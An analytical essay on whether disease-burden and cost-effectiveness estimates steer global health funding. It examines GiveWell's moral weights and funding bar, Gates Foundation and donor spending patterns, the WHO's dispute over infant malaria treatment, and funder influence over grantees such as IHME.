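Other donors' plans matter more when a grant is very large. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026) describes its biggest grant so far, $276 million for 92 million nets. GiveWell expects the grant to put only about 46 million additional nets into people's homes. The Global Fund would otherwise have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets, and GiveWell now expects it to spend that money on delivery alone. GiveWell will provide about two-thirds of the money for the country's net campaigns, and it worries that other donors may cut back in later years. Its December 2024 model did not explicitly account for that longer-term effect, an omission that matters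 more now that GiveWell is the dominant donor.

### Changing one moral weight

The weight of 116 for a young child's death is a value judgement. In early 2019 GiveWell's weight for a child's death was 48. The next table shows the results for Ituri and Nigeria when the models use 48 and nothing else changes. For comparison, it includes an invented programme that only raises incomes.

| Programme | Multiple with a weight of 116 | Multiple with a weight of 48 |
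|---|---|---|
| Nets in Ituri | 16 | about 10 |
| Nets in Nigeria | 15 | about 10.5 |
| Invented income programme | 12 | 12 |

In Ituri, the 9 from preventing young children's deaths becomes 9 × 48 ÷ 116, or 3.7. The 5.3 from preventing older people's deaths and raising later income doesn't change. The sum is 9.0, which the remaining adjustments bring to about 10. Nigeria's total falls by less because preventing young children's deaths makes up 50% of the benefits there, compared with 63% in Ituri.

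The two net campaigns swap places, but the difference between them is far too small for GiveWell to act on. More importantly, the income programme moves from last place to first. GiveWell (2025) expects that doubling the value it places on extra consumption (the goods and services people use) would have a similar effect. Some programmes that raise incomes would then clear its threshold, and it would probably fund more of them and fewer that save lives.

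Nets would still qualify at either weight, since the current threshold is 6. GiveWell (2017) tried weights closer to those common in policy analysis and initially found that they would not change its overall view of its top charities' relative cost-effectiveness. The choice of weights probably matters most for programmes near the threshold and for the balance between saving lives and raising incomes.

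### Where the moral weights come from

GiveWell's unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for one year. An older set of inputs to GiveWell's model gives the value of raising a person's consumption from *a* to *b* for a year as 1.44 × ln(*b*/*a*), so doubling it is worth 1 unit and a 10% rise is worth about 0.14. A given sum therefore counts for more when it goes to a poorer person, because it raises that person's consumption by a larger percentage.

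On this scale, averting a newborn's death is worth 84 units. The value peaks at 134 for children aged five to nine, then falls to 86 at age forty and 12 for people over 80. A malaria programme's weight depends on the ages of the people it saves, so nets have a single figure of 116 for children under five. In the burden figures, a newborn's death counts for far more than a forty-year-old's because far more years of life are lost, but GiveWell gives the two deaths almost the same weight.

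GiveWell values averting a year lived with disability at 2.3 units. Its example is clubfoot, for which it uses an IHME disability weight of 0.237. If the benefit of treatment lasts 50 years, each child gains 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 27 units. Treating five children is worth about 136 units, slightly more than the 134 for saving a five-year-old's life. If GiveWell valued averting a year of disability at 2.2 units instead, treating the five children would be worth less than saving that life.

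At first, any member of GiveWell's staff could propose a set of weights, and the model combined them. Staff knew the programmes well but knew little about the lives of the people the programmes served, and the weights shifted as staff joined and left. GiveWell therefore paid IDinsight, a research organisation that works in poor countries, to survey people similar to those GiveWell's charities serve.

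IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes the 2018–19 survey of 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya. Some questions measured what people would give up to reduce their own risk of death. Others offered a choice between two programmes for a community, one that saved more lives and one that gave more people cash. Respondents valued saving lives more highly, relative to extra income, than GiveWell's staff had. They also valued young children's lives above adults', whereas the staff had given a weight of 48 to a child and 85 to an adult.

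Many respondents chose the programme that saved more lives however much cash the other one offered. IDinsight calls them "never-switchers". Taken literally, their answers give a life infinite value compared with cash, which a model can't use as a weight. These respondents may have been stating a moral principle or not taking the hypothetical sums seriously. In a later document on its weights, GiveWell did not accept the results as a true, credible set of preferences. It nevertheless raised both weights to 100, combining the survey with its earlier work. The survey clearly supported higher weights, particularly for children, but GiveWell chose the figure of 100 itself.

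The survey could not distinguish well between narrower age groups, so in 2020 GiveWell asked roughly 70 of its largest donors how they valued deaths at different ages. It used their answers to replace the flat value of 100 with the current age curve. GiveWell acknowledges that these donors mostly had similar backgrounds and knew little about the lives of the people concerned. Its comparison between the death of a newborn and that of a five-year-old therefore depends partly on the opinions of the people who pay for the grants.

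In 2025 GiveWell paid IDinsight to try again, with pilots in Kenya and India. Interviewers gave people time to think, checked that they had understood, and in some versions offered rewards designed to encourage honest answers. The answers were no more consistent than those from the 2019 methods, and many people still put saving lives above even large amounts of cash. The Kenyan results were fairly close to the earlier ones. Although the pilots didn't supply the missing number, they make simple confusion a less likely explanation for the refusals.

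IDinsight suggests that GiveWell may be among the world's "most democratic private philanthropic foundations". This is generous, because respondents have no say in how GiveWell uses their answers, and GiveWell pays IDinsight to run the surveys. Still, GiveWell publishes the weights and a tool that lets readers substitute their own. It also calls its present approach unsatisfactory, a collection of ad hoc projects without a clear rationale. Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) proposes deriving the weights from people's reported life satisfaction, and GiveWell has said it may make more use of such measures.

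### The cash benchmark and the funding bar

GiveWell divides a programme's value per dollar by the value per dollar of giving cash to the very poor, because the raw figure means little to most people. Cash is also a sensible minimum, since money spent on a programme ought to do more good than the same money given directly to the poor.

Until November 2025 the benchmark was the main programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor households cash without conditions. New research led GiveWell to more than triple its estimate of that programme's value, but GiveWell announced that its grantmaking would not change (GiveDirectly, 2024). Under the old definition, every other programme's multiple would have fallen by a factor of three or four, so a net campaign rated at 16 times the benchmark would have dropped to 4 or 5.

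GiveWell now defines the benchmark as the cost of doubling consumption for someone living on $2.15 a day, adjusted for local prices. This definition leaves out any effect of cash on health or on the wider economy. It puts the cost of one unit of value at roughly $300, about the same as before, and GiveWell says it chose the definition partly for that reason. Keeping the scale stable makes old and new grants comparable, but it also makes a large change in the evidence easy to miss. GiveWell used to think that a net programme rated at 16 did 16 times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly's cash programme, and now thinks it does four or five times as much.

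The funding bar is the multiple a programme must reach to get a grant. In an older post, GiveWell described a minimum of two to three times cash. The bar for its top charities was 8 in December 2024, and GiveWell (2025) reports setting it at 8 again in November 2025. The bar has been 6 since the first half of 2026.

GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) explains the latest reduction, from 8 to 6 times the benchmark. GiveWell sets the bar so that it can expect to fund everything above it, so the bar falls when it expects more money. Staff estimate that the change may lead to about $90 million in grants this year that they would not otherwise have made. A programme at 7 times the benchmark would have been below the bar in December 2025 and above it by May 2026, even if neither the programme nor the evidence for it had changed.

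Much of the new money comes from Coefficient Giving, which raised its 2026 allocation for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion and called the increase a "one-off surge". It has also halved the bar for its own global health grants, though it measures that bar in a different unit from GiveWell's. It warns that the future funding behind the lower bar depends on very volatile assets and may never arrive. If it doesn't, GiveWell may have to raise its own bar again, and charities near the threshold could lose their chance of a grant because asset prices fell.

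### What else decides a grant

GiveWell calls cost-effectiveness the most important input into its recommendations and describes its estimates as "extremely rough". It uses the model mainly to establish whether a programme meets its cost-effectiveness threshold, and doesn't design it to rank programmes well above that threshold. In an older post, GiveWell treated differences of less than two or three times as too uncertain to rely on. When estimates are close, it relies heavily on other factors, such as an organisation's track record. The model leaves out how well a charity copes with unexpected events and whether it would be better to wait before committing money.

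GiveWell gave three reasons for the Ituri grant. One was to learn how AMF would manage a distribution, since AMF had mostly bought nets and monitored campaigns that others ran. GiveWell also recorded predictions it can check later, including a 40% chance that it will conclude by the end of 2028 that net use in Ituri is more than 10% below the national average.

Judgement played a larger part in the $276 million grant. GiveWell's best estimate was again 16 times the benchmark, but the middle half of its range ran from 5.4 to 20.8 times. These figures imply at least a one-in-four chance that its largest grant was below the bar of 6. GiveWell went ahead because it considered most plausible outcomes good enough and had high confidence in AMF.

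One reason GiveWell gave for that confidence was that AMF is "broadly aligned with GiveWell on the fundamentals of cost-effectiveness". AMF looks for low prices and sends nets to places with a lot of malaria, and GiveWell says it has long done so consistently. This is some evidence of selection, because GiveWell counts existing agreement in a charity's favour. But GiveWell has supported AMF's campaigns since 2012, long enough for the charity's priorities to have moved towards its funder's.

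## Spending data: does money follow the estimates?

Some observers credit burden estimates with moving large sums of money. Littoz-Monnet (2026), in *Philanthropy is reshaping global health. Here's how*, argues that they helped to scale up programmes against malaria and HIV. If donors act on the estimates, more money should go to the diseases that take away the most health, and to the countries that suffer most from them. Researchers have compared spending with disease burden many times and found a poor match, especially for chronic diseases such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes.

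### The Gates Foundation's grants by disease

The effect of burden estimates on spending should be easiest to find at the Gates Foundation, because its founders used them from the start. In *Misfinancing global health*, Sridhar and Batniji (2008) compared 2005 spending by the foundation, the World Bank, the US government and the Global Fund with deaths and DALYs in low- and middle-income countries in 2001. They sorted 1,006 grants and loans by disease, using keywords in the descriptions. Together the four donors spent $1,029 for each death from HIV/AIDS and $3.21 for each death from a chronic disease, although chronic diseases caused more than half of all deaths. The World Bank provided all of the money for chronic disease. The Gates Foundation made 283 grants worth $826.5 million, and none was for chronic disease or injuries.

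The foundation's spending didn't follow burden closely among infectious diseases either. Dividing its 2005 grants by the DALYs in the same paper gives about $6.00 per DALY for malaria, $1.70 for HIV/AIDS and $1.20 for tuberculosis. The comparison is weak because it covers a single year, and one large grant can change the result.

*The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health* (McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2009) classified the $8.95 billion in grants that the foundation made from 1998 to 2007. Three-quarters of the money went to six areas, which the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Lancet assesses Gates Foundation achievements* lists as HIV/AIDS, malaria, vaccine-preventable diseases, child health, tuberculosis and neglected tropical diseases. Less than 3% went to chronic disease, according to *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships*.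 More than a third paid for research, mainly on vaccines and microbicides (products meant to prevent HIV infection). In an accompanying editorial, The Lancet asked the foundation for a grant plan that "more accurately reflects the global burden of disease".

IHME opened only in 2007, so its estimates can't have shaped most of these grants. But earlier burden estimates already showed how much health people in poor countries were losing to chronic disease. Gates took from the 1993 report a short list of diseases that kill children. Mental disorders also ranked high in that report, but none is among the ten stated priorities that Sridhar and Batniji list for the foundation. The foundation seems to have used burden figures to choose among the diseases of poor children, not to decide whether those diseases should come first.

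### Aid from all donors

In June 2009 Nirmala Ravishankar, Christopher Murray and colleagues at IHME published a count of health aid from 1990 to 2007 that included private giving, most of which earlier counts had missed. They found that countries with a larger disease burden tended to receive more aid, with some large exceptions. Crosscut's *Gates' funding surge reorders the world of global health* reports that Nicaragua received more than 30 times as much health aid as Turkmenistan, though their burdens were nearly identical. According to an IHME summary (2009), Colombia received three times as much as Mali at a similar level of illness. HIV/AIDS received about three times as much as tuberculosis and malaria, whose combined burden was larger.

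Ravishankar suggested some reasons in Medical Xpress' *Global health funding soars, boosted by unprecedented private giving* (2009). Some well-funded small islands were former colonies of their donors, and elsewhere health aid seemed to coincide with defence spending or efforts against drug trafficking. If these were the reasons, a better burden estimate would have made little difference to those grants.

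Even the overall correlation is doubtful. Esser and Keating Bench (2011), in *Does Global Health Funding Respond to Recipients' Needs*, point out that IHME didn't adjust it for population, and a populous country is likely to have both more illness and more aid. They compared disease burden with government aid and 2,847 foundation grants in 27 countries from 2005 to 2007, and found that burden explained neither. Their results are weaker evidence about the Gates Foundation than one might expect from so many grants, because they left out grants that weren't for a particular country, and much of the foundation's money goes to global bodies and research.

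IHME researchers later reached a similar conclusion. In *Regional variation in the allocation of development assistance for health*, Hanlon, Graves and colleagues (2014) divided each region's aid in 2006–2010 by its burden. For malaria, the result ranged from $62 to $36,030 per DALY. The top figure means little, because Europe and Central Asia have so few malaria cases that even a small grant produces a very high figure. The range for HIV/AIDS, $174 to $749, is harder to dismiss. They concluded that donors had not been particularly sensitive to burden. This is a notable admission from the institute that produces the estimates, although it also serves their interests a little, since they recommend IHME's new data as part of the remedy.

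The most recent study, *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning* (2026), covers far more projects. Stürenburg, Forster and colleagues used a language model to sort 3.7 million aid projects from 2000 to 2022, and checked its classifications against 2,060 projects that people had classified. They found $332 billion of aid for particular diseases. HIV and other sexually transmitted infections received 34% of this aid and caused 6% of the world's disease burden. Chronic diseases, including mental disorders, received 2.5% and caused 59.5%. The burden shares appear to include rich countries that receive no aid, which would exaggerate the mismatch. That can't explain the whole mismatch, because Sridhar and Batniji found a similar one using only low- and middle-income countries.

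Aid follows burden more closely when countries are compared within a single disease group. Stürenburg and colleagues ranked countries by burden and by aid per person. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.71 for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections and 0.78 for malaria and neglected tropical diseases, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Association between Development Assistance for Health and Disease Burden* reports that the correlation for HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria grew stronger between 2005 and 2017. Donors may therefore choose a disease for other reasons, then use burden estimates to decide where to fight it.

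This is the most natural reading of the data, but it doesn't show that the estimates directed the spending. Donors would have known without IHME that southern Africa had a great deal of HIV. Spending can also come to match burden without donors changing what they fund. *Global distribution of research efforts*, which links 8.6 million publications to two decades of burden data, describes a similar case in research. Research has matched burden much better since 1999, mainly because infectious diseases declined in some regions rather than because researchers changed what they worked on.

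### Whether burden is the right yardstick

Voigt and King (2017) argue in *Out of Alignment* that a mismatch between spending and burden needn't mean donors are failing the countries they fund, because donors have to trade off several goals.

Differences in cost are one reason not to divide money in proportion to disease burden. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chronic disease causes 90 million DALYs that cost $1,000 each to avert, while an infectious disease causes 10 million that cost $50 each. A donor who divides $100 million in proportion to burden averts 90,000 DALYs from the chronic disease and 200,000 from the infectious one, or 290,000 in all. Spending the full $100 million on the infectious disease averts 2 million.

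Spending can also diverge from burden when donors are trying to eradicate a disease. The four donors in Sridhar and Batniji's study spent $214 million on polio in 2005, although the burden data recorded no polio deaths in low- and middle-income countries in 2001. A donor who strictly followed burden would stop funding an eradication campaign shortly before it succeeded.

Voigt and King also object to how the comparison adds up harms. Sixty DALYs could be the death of one child with 60 years left to live, or 600 people each spending a year with an illness that has a disability weight of 0.1. A donor may reasonably care more about the child. Sridhar and Batniji call a perfect match a baseline rather than an ideal, but the objection still applies to them because that baseline treats the two harms as equal.

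*Should health research funding be proportional to the burden of disease?* defends proportional funding only for research, with extra weight for severe conditions, and only where scientific opportunities are equal. In practice, a dollar does more good against some diseases than others, so Voigt and King have the stronger argument about what donors should do. But donors who have good reasons not to follow burden estimates still aren't following them, so the argument doesn't support the claim that the estimates move money.

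### Whether donors follow cost-effectiveness instead

Donors might look indifferent to disease burden because they allocate aid by cost-effectiveness instead. *Health Aid Is Allocated Efficiently, But Not Optimally* (Bendavid, Duong and colleagues, 2015) tested this in the twenty countries that received the most health aid. It compared 551 published estimates of what it costs to gain a year of healthy life, or a similar unit, with the aid for each type of disease.

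| Type of programme | Median cost per year gained | Aid to the twenty countries, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | $8 | $2.6 billion |
| Malaria | $10 | $4.0 billion |
| HIV | $49 | $24.4 billion |
| Maternal, newborn and child health | $68 | $16.1 billion |
| Chronic diseases | $187 | $0.5 billion |

Overall, more aid went to types of programme with lower costs, and each additional $1 billion was associated with a cost about $163 lower per year gained. This result was only just statistically significant, and in the simplest version of the analysis, leaving out any one of fifteen of the countries made it non-significant. It held up better when the analysis used the logarithm of aid. Published studies may also favour diseases that donors already fund, which would make the match between aid and cost-effectiveness look better than it is.

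The totals in the table suggest that cost-effectiveness only partly explains where the money went. Chronic disease had the highest median cost and received the least money, as we would expect if donors follow cost-effectiveness. But tuberculosis and malaria, which were the cheapest to fight, received far less than HIV or maternal and child health. Bendavid and colleagues calculate that moving as much as 61% of HIV aid to tuberculosis, or 80% to malaria, would have matched aid more closely to cost-effectiveness.

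Some treatments for chronic disease are also more cost-effective than the category's median. Aspirin and beta-blockers for heart disease are generally very cost-effective, but donors commonly underfund chronic disease. Antiretroviral drugs are relatively expensive, yet HIV usually gets the most funding. A donor who chose by treatment rather than by category would probably fund some heart medicine.

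The numbers may also have little influence on donors who already want something else. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* cites a study by Stuckler and colleagues, which found that the WHO gave 87% of its 1994–2007 budget to infectious diseases, although it published burden estimates itself and these diseases caused less than 15% of the world's deaths and DALYs. *One step forward, one step sideways* adds that, in the WHO's African and Western Pacific regions, the mismatch was worse in voluntary contributions, which donors mostly give for specific diseases, than in the regular budget. The same article reports Shiffman's calculation of what 42 donors gave for 20 infectious diseases between 1996 and 2003. Polio received almost $2,500 a year per DALY, while acute respiratory infections, which include pneumonia, a disease on the short list that had impressed Gates,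 received $0.58.

Most of the evidence fits an account in which donors choose diseases for political and historical reasons, and because some programmes produce quick, visible results. In this account, high average costs also discourage donors from funding work on chronic disease, and burden estimates could have the most influence on which countries donors choose.

### GiveWell's grants by programme

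GiveWell directed $1.15 billion to its current top charities between 2009 and 2023. Its account of the charities' impact lists the number of nets, treatments and vaccinations, but not how the money was divided. Multiplying those numbers by GiveWell's unit costs gives a rough breakdown.

| Programme | People or items reached | Cost of each | Implied spending | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
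| Preventive malaria medicine | 65.2 million children | $7 | $456 million | $4,500 |
| Malaria nets | 76.6 million nets | $5 | $383 million | $5,500 |
| Vitamin A supplements | 120.7 million children | $2 | $241 million | $3,500 |
| Incentives for vaccination | 921,000 infants | $148 | $136 million | $4,500 |

The implied total is $1.22 billion, about 6% too high, because GiveWell rounds the unit costs and bases them on grants from 2021 to 2023. The vitamin A figure is the least certain because its unit cost is only $2, so rounding affects it most. But about 70% of the money clearly went to preventing malaria. The 2026 grant of $276 million for nets, equal to almost a quarter of the table's total, will increase that share.

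These totals don't follow average cost-effectiveness. Vitamin A has the lowest cost per life saved and received about a fifth of the money, while nets have the highest and received nearly a third. GiveWell could still be following its model, because costs vary by place, as they did between Borno and Togo, and a cheap programme can run out of good places to expand. Once a grant clears the funding bar, how much the programme receives depends largely on how many more people it can reach.

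GiveWell's staff use the model to choose grants, so it is unsurprising that the grants broadly fit it. The fit shows that the model influences GiveWell, but not whether it influences charities.

Studies that compare aid with burden can make a funder look badly misaligned even if it relies on burden estimates in grant after grant. Malaria and neglected tropical diseases together cause about 5% of the world's burden in Stürenburg and colleagues' data, so a funder that spends 70% of its money on malaria appears to ignore burden. But GiveWell uses burden estimates in its calculations. In April 2024 it estimated that malaria medicine was roughly twice as cost-effective in Burkina Faso as in Chad, largely because malaria killed more people in Burkina Faso. Large mismatches therefore show that donors don't simply divide money according to burden, but burden estimates may still affect particular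 decisions.

### What grant records leave out

Grant records show who paid whom, and for what, but not why the recipient wanted to do the work. PATH, a Seattle non-profit that develops health technology, received 47 Gates Foundation grants worth $949 million between 1998 and 2007, mostly for medical research. McCoy and colleagues report that the foundation helped raise PATH's yearly spending from less than $20 million to more than $150 million in a decade. The list of grants would look the same whether the foundation persuaded PATH to do the work, pressured it, or chose it because it already wanted to.

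Pressure is plausible where recipients depend heavily on donors. Sridhar and Batniji report that ministers in Tanzania, Kenya and Uganda said donors supplied 40–60% of their health ministries' budgets. A minister in that position would find it hard to refuse money for HIV, but might also think HIV was the right priority.

The records also don't show what would have happened without the grant. Crosscut reports that, for a time, Mexico's treasury cut the health ministry's budget by a dollar for every dollar of health aid it received. An aid database would count each dollar of aid as money for health, although the ministry had no more to spend than before.

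## What grantees and officials say: memos, fieldwork and surveys

Grant records don't show motives, so this section draws on testimony from grantees and people who worked alongside them. People who depend on a funder may keep quiet about it, while those who speak out may have a grievance or no grant to lose.

### The WHO's malaria chief complains

In late 2007 Arata Kochi, who ran the WHO's malaria programme, wrote a memo to Director-General Margaret Chan about the growing influence of the Gates Foundation. The New York Times obtained the memo and described it the following February in *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil 2008). The foundation had put about $1.2 billion into malaria research since 2000. In the late 1990s all funders together had spent as little as $84 million a year on it.

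Kochi accepted that the money was crucial but had two complaints about it. One was about peer review. He wrote that many of the leading malaria scientists now belonged to a "cartel" whose members' research funding was linked. Because each had an interest in protecting the others' work, he argued, independent reviewers were becoming harder to find.

He also complained that the foundation wanted the research it had paid for to become WHO policy. His example was a preventive treatment in which babies get a dose of an old malaria drug at routine vaccinations, at about two, three and nine months, whether or not they are ill. WHO scientists had doubts because each dose protected a baby for only about a month, the drug could in rare cases cause fatal reactions, and malaria parasites were becoming resistant to it. Kochi wrote that these objections met "intense and aggressive opposition" from the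 foundation and the scientists it backed.

Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health work, denied that it held scientists captive and said it encouraged a lot of outside review. But he said he did not know the details of the dispute over infants, so he left Kochi's only example unanswered. A WHO spokeswoman described the memo as the view of one department. She said committees set the agency's policies, and not all of their members were Gates-funded scientists.

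Kochi is a better witness than most because he signed his name and was writing to his boss, not to the press. But he also had reasons to resent the foundation, which was taking over work that the WHO regarded as its own. He had lost an earlier post leading the fight against tuberculosis, partly because he had offended donors. Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa, told McNeil that the memo was "dead right", but he thought scientists feared one senior manager at the foundation, not the foundation itself. Yamada rejected Attaran's description of the manager.

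Shortly before the leak, several WHO department heads received copies of the memo and were asked in a note whether they were having similar trouble. McNeil does not report any replies. They would have been more informative than the memo, because they would have included departments with nothing to complain about.

### What the WHO decided

*When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough* (D'Souza and Parkhurst, 2018) reconstructs the dispute from documents and 29 interviews with foundation staff, researchers, WHO staff and the WHO's outside advisers. It began in 2001, when researchers in Tanzania reported that the treatment had reduced malaria cases among infants by 59% in a trial. Two years later the scientists involved formed a consortium with others from research institutions, the WHO and UNICEF, and the Gates Foundation paid for it. The consortium planned to have enough evidence for a policy recommendation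 by the end of 2005 and to see the treatment in use by the end of 2008. One interviewee recalled that the planned decision date was called the "green line" because people assumed the decision would be to go ahead.

The WHO's expert group recommended the treatment in October 2006, provided that countries monitored it closely. Early in 2007 researchers reported severe adverse reactions in new trials, and in October 2007 the group withdrew its recommendation until it had more data. Meanwhile the foundation had commissioned its own review from the US Institute of Medicine, which concluded in July 2008 that the treatment was worth further investment. The WHO's group endorsed the treatment in April 2009, and the WHO issued its recommendation in March 2010, according to CDC's *Intermittent Preventive Treatment During Infancy (IPTi)*.

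The interviews support Kochi on the main point. People on several sides remembered a bitter fight, and one described aggression from some researchers and foundation staff, and from the WHO in return. The pressure failed at first. The expert group withdrew its support while the consortium was pushing hardest, and interviewees thought the Institute of Medicine's review annoyed people at the WHO but had no other effect there.

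The group's reason for changing its mind in 2009 is less clear. It had asked for more data and received them, so the simpler explanation is that its members were persuaded. But the interviews took place in 2014 and 2015, and an expert who had given in to a funder probably would not have admitted it.

The researchers look more like a case of selection, because the trial's success had made them enthusiastic about the treatment before the foundation funded the consortium. The grant gave them a timetable and a stake in the WHO's answer, and other people came to see them as advocates. Some interviewees wondered whether such committed researchers had looked hard enough for side effects.

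D'Souza and Parkhurst compare this dispute with the WHO's decision on a similar treatment, which gives children under five medicine once a month during the malaria season. GiveWell has since directed large sums to that treatment. The Gates Foundation funded studies of both treatments.

| | Treatment for infants | Seasonal treatment for young children |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in cases, first trial | 59% (Tanzania, 2001) | 86% (Senegal, 2006) |
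| Reduction in cases, all trials combined | 30% | 75% |
| Formal consortium with a policy goal | Yes | No |
| WHO recommendation | March 2010 | March 2012 |
| How participants remember the process | A fight | A model |

Gates money alone therefore didn't cause the fight. Another plausible cause is the consortium's promise of a policy by a set date, which made any delay by the WHO look like obstruction. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two cases differed in other ways. The seasonal treatment worked better, and its trials all took place in one part of West Africa, where countries later used it, so the experts had an easier decision. By then the WHO had also reformed its committees, and the second group of researchers could learn from the first group's troubles.

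Governments were slow to take up the infant treatment after the WHO recommended it. Only Sierra Leone adopted it at first, in 2016. Unitaid's *End of Project Evaluation PMC Final Report* (2025) attributes the slow uptake to restrictive national policies, low demand and poor supply. Unitaid, an agency that helps bring new treatments to poor countries, has since paid for a project to expand the treatment's use. Nearly one million children under two in eight countries received a first dose in 2024, according to PSI's *Plus Project contributes to PMC chapter in World Malaria Report 2025* (2025). The foundation's support was not enough to make health ministries adopt this programme, since it took six years for the first country to do so.

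The WHO has also become more favourable to the treatment. MESA's *New WHO recommendations for perennial malaria chemoprevention in young children (PMC)* (2022) explains that the WHO dropped the fixed schedule of three doses and allowed countries to treat some children beyond their first birthday. It also removed a restriction on using the drug where resistance was common, because the drug still prevented malaria there. That finding weakens one of the doubts WHO scientists had in 2007, and the scientists backed by the foundation may have been right about the treatment. But Kochi's complaint was about independent review, and a funder that can hurry reviewers could also lead them to recommend a bad treatment.

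The argument was about clinical trials, and nobody in it was asking the WHO to accept an IHME burden estimate. It is therefore evidence of how the foundation behaved when it wanted its research adopted, but not of the effect of its numbers.

### Inside the Bloomberg tobacco programme

David Reubi of King's College London studied a programme in which burden estimates did play a part. The Bloomberg Initiative, which the businessman Michael Bloomberg launched in 2007 while mayor of New York, aims to reduce smoking in poorer countries. The Gates Foundation joined a year later with $125 million. Reubi's *Epidemiological accountability* (2018) draws on archives, visits and interviews with people at several levels of the programme.

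The funders seem to have chosen tobacco because of the numbers. An epidemiologist who helped to design the programme told Reubi that the choice "came entirely from the data". Smoking was killing more than six million people a year, compared with three million for AIDS, two million for tuberculosis and one million for malaria. Another said that Bill Gates became interested in tobacco after reading the Global Burden of Disease and working out how many lives could be saved. Both were describing their own profession's influence, so they may have overstated it. But their account fits the timing of the foundation's spending, almost none of which had gone to chronic disease before then.

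Experts at the two foundations had already made the main choices for everyone below them. They set the strategy, the targets, the division of the money and a package of six policies: advertising bans, smoke-free places, help with quitting, tobacco taxes, public campaigns and warning labels. A middle layer of organisations, including the WHO's tobacco programme and several American charities, gave technical help and passed on small grants. Local campaigners and government agencies then worked to get the policies adopted.

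The funders and their intermediaries supervised the work closely. Grantees wrote monthly, quarterly and final reports, and took phone calls as often as twice a week. They also logged their workshops and their meetings with politicians. Auditors visited to check receipts and time sheets. One grantee had to take an inspector to see about thirteen partners, including members of parliament and journalists, so that the inspector could ask them whether the grantee's reports were true. An experienced grant administrator said that government donors, such as the American aid agency USAID, tended instead to write a cheque and ask a year later what had happened.

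Grantees received the next instalment only if they met agreed milestones. This certainly put pressure on them, but it is less clear what the pressure changed. Reubi's interviewees describe new record-keeping habits, new accountants paid for with extra money from the funders, and training in project management. None of those he quotes says that the funders made them drop a policy they preferred. Many grantees were already anti-smoking campaigners, so the funders seem to have selected groups that worked on tobacco rather than drawn them away from other causes. The fixed package may still have displaced local ideas about how to fight smoking, but to know that, we would need to see the groups' plans from before Bloomberg's money arrived.

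The programme also used the grantees' reports to estimate how many lives it had saved. Its computer models combined the reported activities with the policies that countries had adopted and surveys of smoking. A Bloomberg expert told an audience of grantees that the estimate had doubled from 7 million to 14 million. Reubi mentions several reasons to distrust such figures, most of them from a critique of the Global Fund's similar claims. Grantees who are paid for results have an incentive to exaggerate them, and several programmes may take credit for saving the same lives. A grantee in the audience would have found it awkward to dispute an estimate based partly on his own monthly reports.

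Reubi argues that foundations have created a new form of accountability, which combines business auditing with disease statistics, though critics often say that foundations answer to nobody. He concedes that they are not accountable to the public as a government is, but says they answer to global health experts, who can read the published data and object in journals. He thinks such objections have already forced philanthropists to change how they work, but gives no example of a decision that changed.

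He is right that the programme is full of checks, but most of them hold grantees accountable to funders. Reubi compares the experts with Microsoft's shareholders, who could sell their shares, and New York's voters, who could remove Bloomberg from office. An expert who finds a mistake in the estimate of lives saved can publish an article about it, but the foundations can ignore the article. Some of the experts best placed to write such an article also work for organisations that the foundations fund.

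### Changing before the money arrives

The first section tested for selection by asking whether an organisation's plans were the same before and after its first grant. The WHO's work on high blood pressure shows a weakness in that test, because an organisation can adapt to attract a funder before it receives a grant. *Knowledge politics in global governance* (Littoz-Monnet and Osorio Garate, 2023) draws on documents and 14 interviews at the WHO, IHME and organisations funded by Bloomberg. It reports that the WHO began to describe chronic disease in language meant to appeal to private investors, and that this prompted Bloomberg Philanthropies to become a partner. Bloomberg's organisations then helped to design the WHO's treatment packages and calculated how many lives the packages would save.

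If that is the right order of events, the WHO adapted to funders before this one had paid for anything. An observer who compared its plans just before and just after the partnership would find little change and call it selection. The same could be true of a small charity that rewrites its strategy to fit a funder's criteria before it applies. To detect this, a researcher would have to start from before the organisation knew what the funder wanted.

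Littoz-Monnet and Osorio Garate rely heavily on how organisations word their documents, but an agency can easily describe a clinic as an investment and run it exactly as before. They also argue, however, that the partnership affected the work itself, by favouring simple, universal treatments over ones adapted to local conditions and by making data collection a priority.

### Silence about IHME

Manjari Mahajan interviewed the UNICEF official who would not criticise IHME in public for fear of losing polio money for *The IHME in the Shifting Landscape of Global Health Metrics* (Mahajan, 2019). The paper examines the shift from statistics produced by governments and international agencies to statistics produced by private bodies. Mahajan argues that this shift may be eroding poorer states' ability to understand their health problems on their own terms.

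The remark is unusual because the polio money had nothing to do with IHME. If that fear is common, a funder that provides a large enough share of a field's funding can protect its numbers from criticism without doing anything or even knowing it. The Nation reports that some scholars call this reluctance "the Bill chill".

The fear that the UNICEF official described is not universal, even inside international agencies. Mathers was still at the WHO, which also receives Gates money, when he served as a scientific adviser to IHME. He told The Nation that he left because Murray would not share basic information about how the institute made its estimates, and that "we couldn't put our names to the results". Patrick Gerland, a demographer at the United Nations, criticised the peer review of IHME's papers under his own name.

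Nobody can tell from such interviews how common it is. Academics funded by others can criticise the foundation freely, so they are overrepresented among its named critics. Some of those who depend on it will speak only anonymously, and readers can't check what an anonymous source stood to lose or whether he had another quarrel with IHME. People who find the estimates useful have little reason to contact a journalist. A good estimate would need a confidential survey of a random sample of officials, with and without Gates grants. The survey would compare the two groups' private opinions of IHME and count how many in each would repeat their answers in public.

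### IHME as a grantee

IHME influences other organisations, but it is also one of the foundation's largest grantees. The evidence about its position as a grantee is unusually direct and includes a contract.

The clause that lets the foundation approve senior appointments is best understood as continuing selection. A funder normally chooses an organisation once, when it makes the grant, but this clause lets the foundation choose again whenever a leader leaves. The foundation then has less need to put pressure on leaders, because it has already approved them. The clause about press releases is closer to ordinary pressure, but it affects how IHME announces its findings, not the findings themselves.

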